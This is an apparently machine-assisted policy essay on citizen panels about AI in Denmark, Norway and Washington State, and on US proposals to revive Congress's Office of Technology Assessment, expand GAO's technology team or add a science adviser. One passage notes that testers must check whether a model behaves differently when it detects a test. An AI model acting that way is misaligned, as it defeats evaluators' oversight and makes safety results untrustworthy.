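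The organisation has meanwhile grown by working for other clients, including the European Commission. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* announced a merger with DeltagerDanmark, a Danish participation organisation, that would bring the staff to 65, up from about 12 in the early 2000s. The organisation took the name Democracy X in 2024, the year after the merger.

### Danish and Norwegian citizens on AI

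Democracy X is holding citizen labs between February and December 2026 on an AI assistant for Denmark's digital public services. It is running them with CAISA, a Danish university cluster, in connection with the national AI taskforce. According to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*, the labs ask what citizens think of such an assistant, what they hope and fear, and which values should guide its development and introduction. EPTA gives no number of participants and no conclusions, and mentions no authority that has promised to respond. The taskforce wrote its report, Taskforce for Kunstig Intelligens' *Mere tid til det vigtige* (2025), for the government, the municipalities and the regions. The labs' findings are therefore more likely to reach the people who run public services than to reach parliament.

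On 21 October 2026, before the labs had finished, the Agency for Digital Government announced that it had chosen a company, Nine, to help build the assistant and the systems behind it, according to EconoTimes' *Denmark Awards Nine Contract for Shared Public-Sector AI Assistant* (2026). Citizens can still influence how the assistant works, but whether Denmark should have one seems to be settled, much as the future of environmental economics was in 2003.

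The Norwegian Board of Technology held a citizen workshop on its own initiative and published a report on it in June 2025 (EPTA, *Citizen Workshop*, 2025). It invited 26 randomly selected people to discuss three imaginary services: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personal AI psychologist, and a system that predicts which young people may need help. The participants talked in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and filled in a survey.

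The participants were broadly positive about AI in public services. Some of their eight pieces of advice, such as strong data security and equal access, would be hard to oppose. Others could change what an authority does, such as the advice to start using AI where the consequences of a mistake are small, to be cautious with predictions about people, and to spend any savings on better services. The participants accepted AI as a supplement to human professionals but not always as a replacement. They addressed their advice to public authorities in general, so no particular minister or agency has to answer it.

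In spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent about 40 hours over three weekends developing recommendations for the county administration's own use of AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. This panel had a more definite recipient for its advice, the body that will use the technology. Such a panel can at least check later what that body did.

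### Which questions about AI suit a panel

The Danish Board's criteria for a conference topic predate today's AI but are still a reasonable guide. A topic should matter to society now, need expert input, have clear limits and involve attitudes that are not yet clear. Many uses of AI in public services meet all four. In *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen argues for informed citizen deliberation on discrimination, fairness and transparency in such systems, where public opinion helps decide whether their use is legitimate.

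Technical testers have to try to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or behaves differently when it detects a test. These are factual questions that fourteen citizens can't answer after two weekends of preparation. But the test results won't determine how much risk is acceptable, or who should bear it. A panel could question the testers in public about their assumptions and then give its own judgement, as the Danish panel did with the economists.

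Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people, is harder to fit into this format because it has no clear limits as a subject. The Norwegian Board of Technology has begun with scenarios of what such AI could mean for Norway. These might break the subject into decisions small enough for a panel, as the three imaginary services did for the workshop.

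## Rebuild, expand or leave alone: the dispute over AI advice to the US Congress

Citizen panels play only a small part in the American dispute. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation and Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute suggested in 2020 that a new technology office for Congress should borrow from participatory methods abroad, as Duffany reports in *Bring back the OTA* (2025). Otherwise, the dispute is about whether Congress should employ more experts, and in which agency.

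### Restoring OTA under a new name

On 29 October 2026 four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would bring back OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would also report on trends of national importance and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. The bill does not specify a funding amount.

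The best argument for the bill is that neither existing agency was designed for this job. GAO mainly evaluates programmes that are already running, and CRS must respond quickly on every subject before Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. An office that dealt only with technology could provide both quick answers and long studies, and both parties would help govern it. Even members with a technical background need such advice. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), the Democratic sponsor Sean Casten is confident he can judge energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives.

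Mark Takano, the lead sponsor, has tried this three times before. The first bill had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). LegiScan's entry for the 2022 version lists 32 Democrats and shows that it also died in committee. The 2023 House version had only 11 sponsors on LegiScan's list, all Democrats, and got no further than the House Administration Committee. A Senate companion that year had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis, but also stalled.

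The 2023 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would have let any member, not just a committee chair, request an assessment from OTA. Staff could have given briefings and helped with draft bills without going to the board. The office would have had to do about as many studies for one party as for the other, and to explain its decisions to whoever had made the request. The bill called for speed but set no deadline, so the two-week rule is a substantial addition.

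When Will wrote about H.R. 10946 on 2 November, it had only been introduced, and Congress had about two months left to pass it. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to start again in 2027. They may have a better chance with Obernolte, who also helped write a draft law of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced AI models.

### Strengthening the GAO's team

Supporters of building on STAA, GAO's technology team, can point out that it already exists. It has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. GAO took 18 years to produce its first 16 technology assessments, but told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 since 2019.

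GAO's work on AI includes *Science & Tech Spotlight: AI Agents*, a two-page explainer published in September 2025, nine months before the Bundestag approved TAB's full study of the subject. GAO also advises members and their staff directly on the implications of AI. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says the team can meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

GAO has filled some of the gaps that its critics identified. Takano (2024), in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, listed four from a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration: help with finding experts, consultation, shorter reports and horizon scanning. GAO now offers at least the last three. It published its first report on emerging trends in November 2024, seven months after Takano's testimony, and plans one every year.

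The team's legal position is weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress set up this work through instructions attached to annual spending bills and, as of 2020, had never given GAO statutory authority for it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give the team a basis in statute. The head of GAO would have to give its staff "complete research independence" and as much administrative independence as practicable. Horizon scanning would become a legal duty, and any member or committee could ask for help. The draft authorises $13.4 million a year for ten years, after which Congress would have to renew the arrangement. GAO could hire AI specialists outside the normal civil service rules and take on fellows for up to two years.

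A law can't easily change an agency's habits. Graves and Schuman asked in 2019 whether GAO, an agency of auditors, could adapt to questions about values or the distant future. Senator Charles Grassley had made a similar point in 1995, when 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58 percent of OTA's. Those figures are out of date, but the concern about culture remains. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that STAA was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

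### A small adviser's office

NAPA thought Congress also needed people who could use the reports it already received. Committees had 38 percent fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981, and members' own offices were struggling to keep up with messages from constituents. NAPA therefore recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a congressional science and technology adviser.

The biotechnology commission has also drafted a bill for this, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). Two congressional committees would recommend six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint one of them as adviser for a renewable five-year term, and the deputy would come from the other agency. This should produce an adviser who knows Congress and can get the two agencies to cooperate, but it rules out an AI researcher who has never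 worked for either.

The adviser's staff would explain scientific matters or assess them on request, help committees recruit technical advisers, and keep a database of fellowships and candidates. The draft, which sets no budget, would also let the adviser lend staff to committees. This may be more useful than another series of reports for a Congress that can't absorb the advice it already has.

The office would hold monthly briefings for members and staff "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". It makes sense to hear from companies because they know things about their products that nobody else does. But Transformer reports that company briefings already fill the gap left by the lack of independent expertise, and the draft doesn't require the adviser to invite a company's critics as well. The minority party would also have little protection, because the two officers who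 appoint the adviser normally belong to the majority in their chambers, and either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution.

### The case for creating nothing new

In 1995 Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, told the House that OTA had "done a good job". He objected that it was redundant because CRS's science division and GAO's scientific staff could do the same work. The House Appropriations Committee added that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutes could supply whatever else Congress needed.

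Others complained about the work itself. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports often came well after the decision. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of putting discrediting President Reagan's missile-defence plan ahead of balanced analysis, but found OTA's quality control as careful as GAO's. Senators heard in 1979 that many of OTA's contracts ran late or over budget, which OTA put down mostly to changes in the scope of the work.

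Congress then did without the office, and for some years the alternatives were poor. CRS dispersed most of its science division among other units in 1999. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment, a pilot study of biometrics for border control, until 2002. Congress used the National Academies more at first, but soon went back to the old level. Packard was therefore wrong about what the other agencies would do, at least in the short run.

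The argument that a new office would duplicate existing work is stronger now than in 1995, because STAA exists. The new office would have to recruit many of the same people and cover many of the same subjects. It also might not last: Michael McCord, a member of NAPA's panel, told a House committee in 2019 that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive OTA, and he doubted that support for a new office could be sustained.

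Relying on outsiders is harder to defend for AI. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, argued in 2006 that university research rarely arrives when Congress needs it and that members have to suspect that outside authors have a hidden agenda. That suspicion is stronger with AI because AI companies have a stake in the rules. Private fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices, but some critics say such programmes are too close to the industry. Kosar, who thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, asks why Congress depends on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

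### Would members use a new office?

Whether Congress should rebuild its Office of Technology Assessment depends partly on why the office closed. Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, blames a lack of demand from members. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the office "a resounding success" and says Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker, destroyed it because its independence infuriated conservatives.

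Some evidence supports Moran's account. The House did not appoint its members to OTA's board in 1995. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, told Duffany that the office got into trouble partly because of its prominent work on missile defence. But Morgan wrote at the time that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to shrink government, which suggests neglect more than revenge. Not all conservatives wanted to close it. Grassley, a Republican who had served on the board since 1987, defended OTA in the Senate. Henry Hyde, another Republican, backed a plan to move most of its staff and money to CRS.

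Gingrich's campaign probably explains why OTA's budget was under threat that year, and the shortage of users probably explains why so few members fought for it. CRS, which answers questions for every member, survived. Grassley knew OTA's work firsthand, but most members had never been able to request a study.

The 2023 version of the bill would have let any member ask for help, which is a sensible response to Goldman's criticism but doesn't answer Moran's. OTA had a bipartisan board and was still closed. A successor would need strong support in both parties, and so far it has little among Republicans. Tillis's staff said in 2025 that he did not intend to sponsor the bill again, and all 34 House members who endorsed a request for OTA funding that May were Democrats.

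The fall in House sponsors from 52 to 11 is also discouraging, although members may see no point in signing a bill that never advances. The number of questions they brought to a new office would be a better measure. The 2023 version of the bill would have required the board to report that number every year.

### Two weeks and two years

OTA usually took 18 months to two years to complete a full study, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. In that time an AI company can replace the model under study, perhaps more than once. A two-week limit would deal with the most common complaint about OTA, but the product would no longer be a full study. In two weeks an expert can explain how a technique works or point out that a definition in a bill is too broad, but there is not enough time for new research, an advisory panel and outside review.

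The 2023 version accounted for this by limiting quick help to what staff could provide from "existing research and staff expertise", so somebody has to do the longer research first. If the new office spends most of its time on two-week answers, it will become a smaller version of CRS with more engineers, and Packard's objection will fully apply to it.

The staffing rule makes long studies even harder, because an expert on leave for a year would return to their regular job before a study at OTA's usual pace was finished. The office could use such people for quick answers and parts of larger projects, but it would need permanent staff to complete an assessment. It could also publish preliminary findings, as the 2023 version allowed. These would suit a subject that changes as fast as AI.

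### Money and independence

Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, in the May 2025 letter. The House had approved the same sum for 2020, but the final spending law left it out. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer.

OTA cost about $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money. Graves estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million, so $6 million would pay for about a sixteenth of one. It is even less than OTA's initial funding of $2 million for 1974, which was worth $8.6 million in 2019 dollars. Congress could begin small and add money as demand grew, as it did with the Administrative Conference of the United States, another agency it stopped funding in 1995. The conference came back in 2009 with $1.5 million and had $3.1 million by 2019. At that pace, a new technology office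 would be giving short answers for a long time before it could afford many full assessments.

Being part of a large agency saves STAA overheads but exposes it to that agency's troubles. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill, *H.R. 4249* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), that would have cut GAO's budget by 49 percent, according to Schuman. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the agency would lose 63 percent of its staff, stop all technical assistance and reduce its investment in science and technology. That November, Congress settled funding for the legislative branch in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown (FedScoop, 2025). STAA seems to have survived. GAO had promised to keep the team, and in 2026 Transformer still put it at more than 100 people.

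The Tech FUTURES draft would not prevent another such attempt, but it would make GAO list STAA separately in its budget requests, so that members could see what they were cutting. A separate office would avoid GAO's quarrels, but Congress could close it by deleting a single budget line, as it did with OTA in 1995 and as the Danish parties did with their Board in 2011. The $13.4 million in the draft is only an authorisation, which permits funding but does not provide it, and OTA has been authorised but unfunded for three decades.

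### Access to unreleased AI models

A member of Congress deciding how to regulate the most advanced AI may need to know about models that only their developers have tested. The law that created OTA lets its board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and the power as the Congressional Research Service describes it is not limited to government bodies. In principle, the board could order an AI company to hand over its internal safety tests, though that would take votes from both parties and the company might well go to court.

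Federal agencies also have to give OTA information on request. The 2023 version left both powers in place, and a revived office would inherit them unless H.R. 10946 removes them. The 1972 law also lets the board withhold trade secrets from publication, which might make companies more willing to cooperate. But the law forbids OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. Unless Congress changed that, the office might have to pay outside specialists to test a model, even with the company's permission.

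The adviser in the Tech CONNECT draft would have no subpoena power. Agencies would have to give it the information it requested unless a law prohibited disclosure, so it would know only what the developer of an unreleased model had told the government or chose to share. Trade secret laws could block some of that information. The Tech FUTURES draft gives STAA no power to obtain information beyond GAO's existing access. It bars STAA's fellows from making commercially valuable information public and lets staff give classified briefings. Universities and think tanks can only ask for information, although a committee that relied on them could still issue its own subpoena.

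People on leave from AI companies could tell Congress a good deal about how their models are built and tested. But they would probably still owe their employers confidentiality, and most would expect to go back within a year. The 1972 law bars OTA's director and deputy from any other employment. The 2023 version left the rules for temporary experts to the board, which would have had to decide whether someone on leave from an AI company could work on a study of that company's models.
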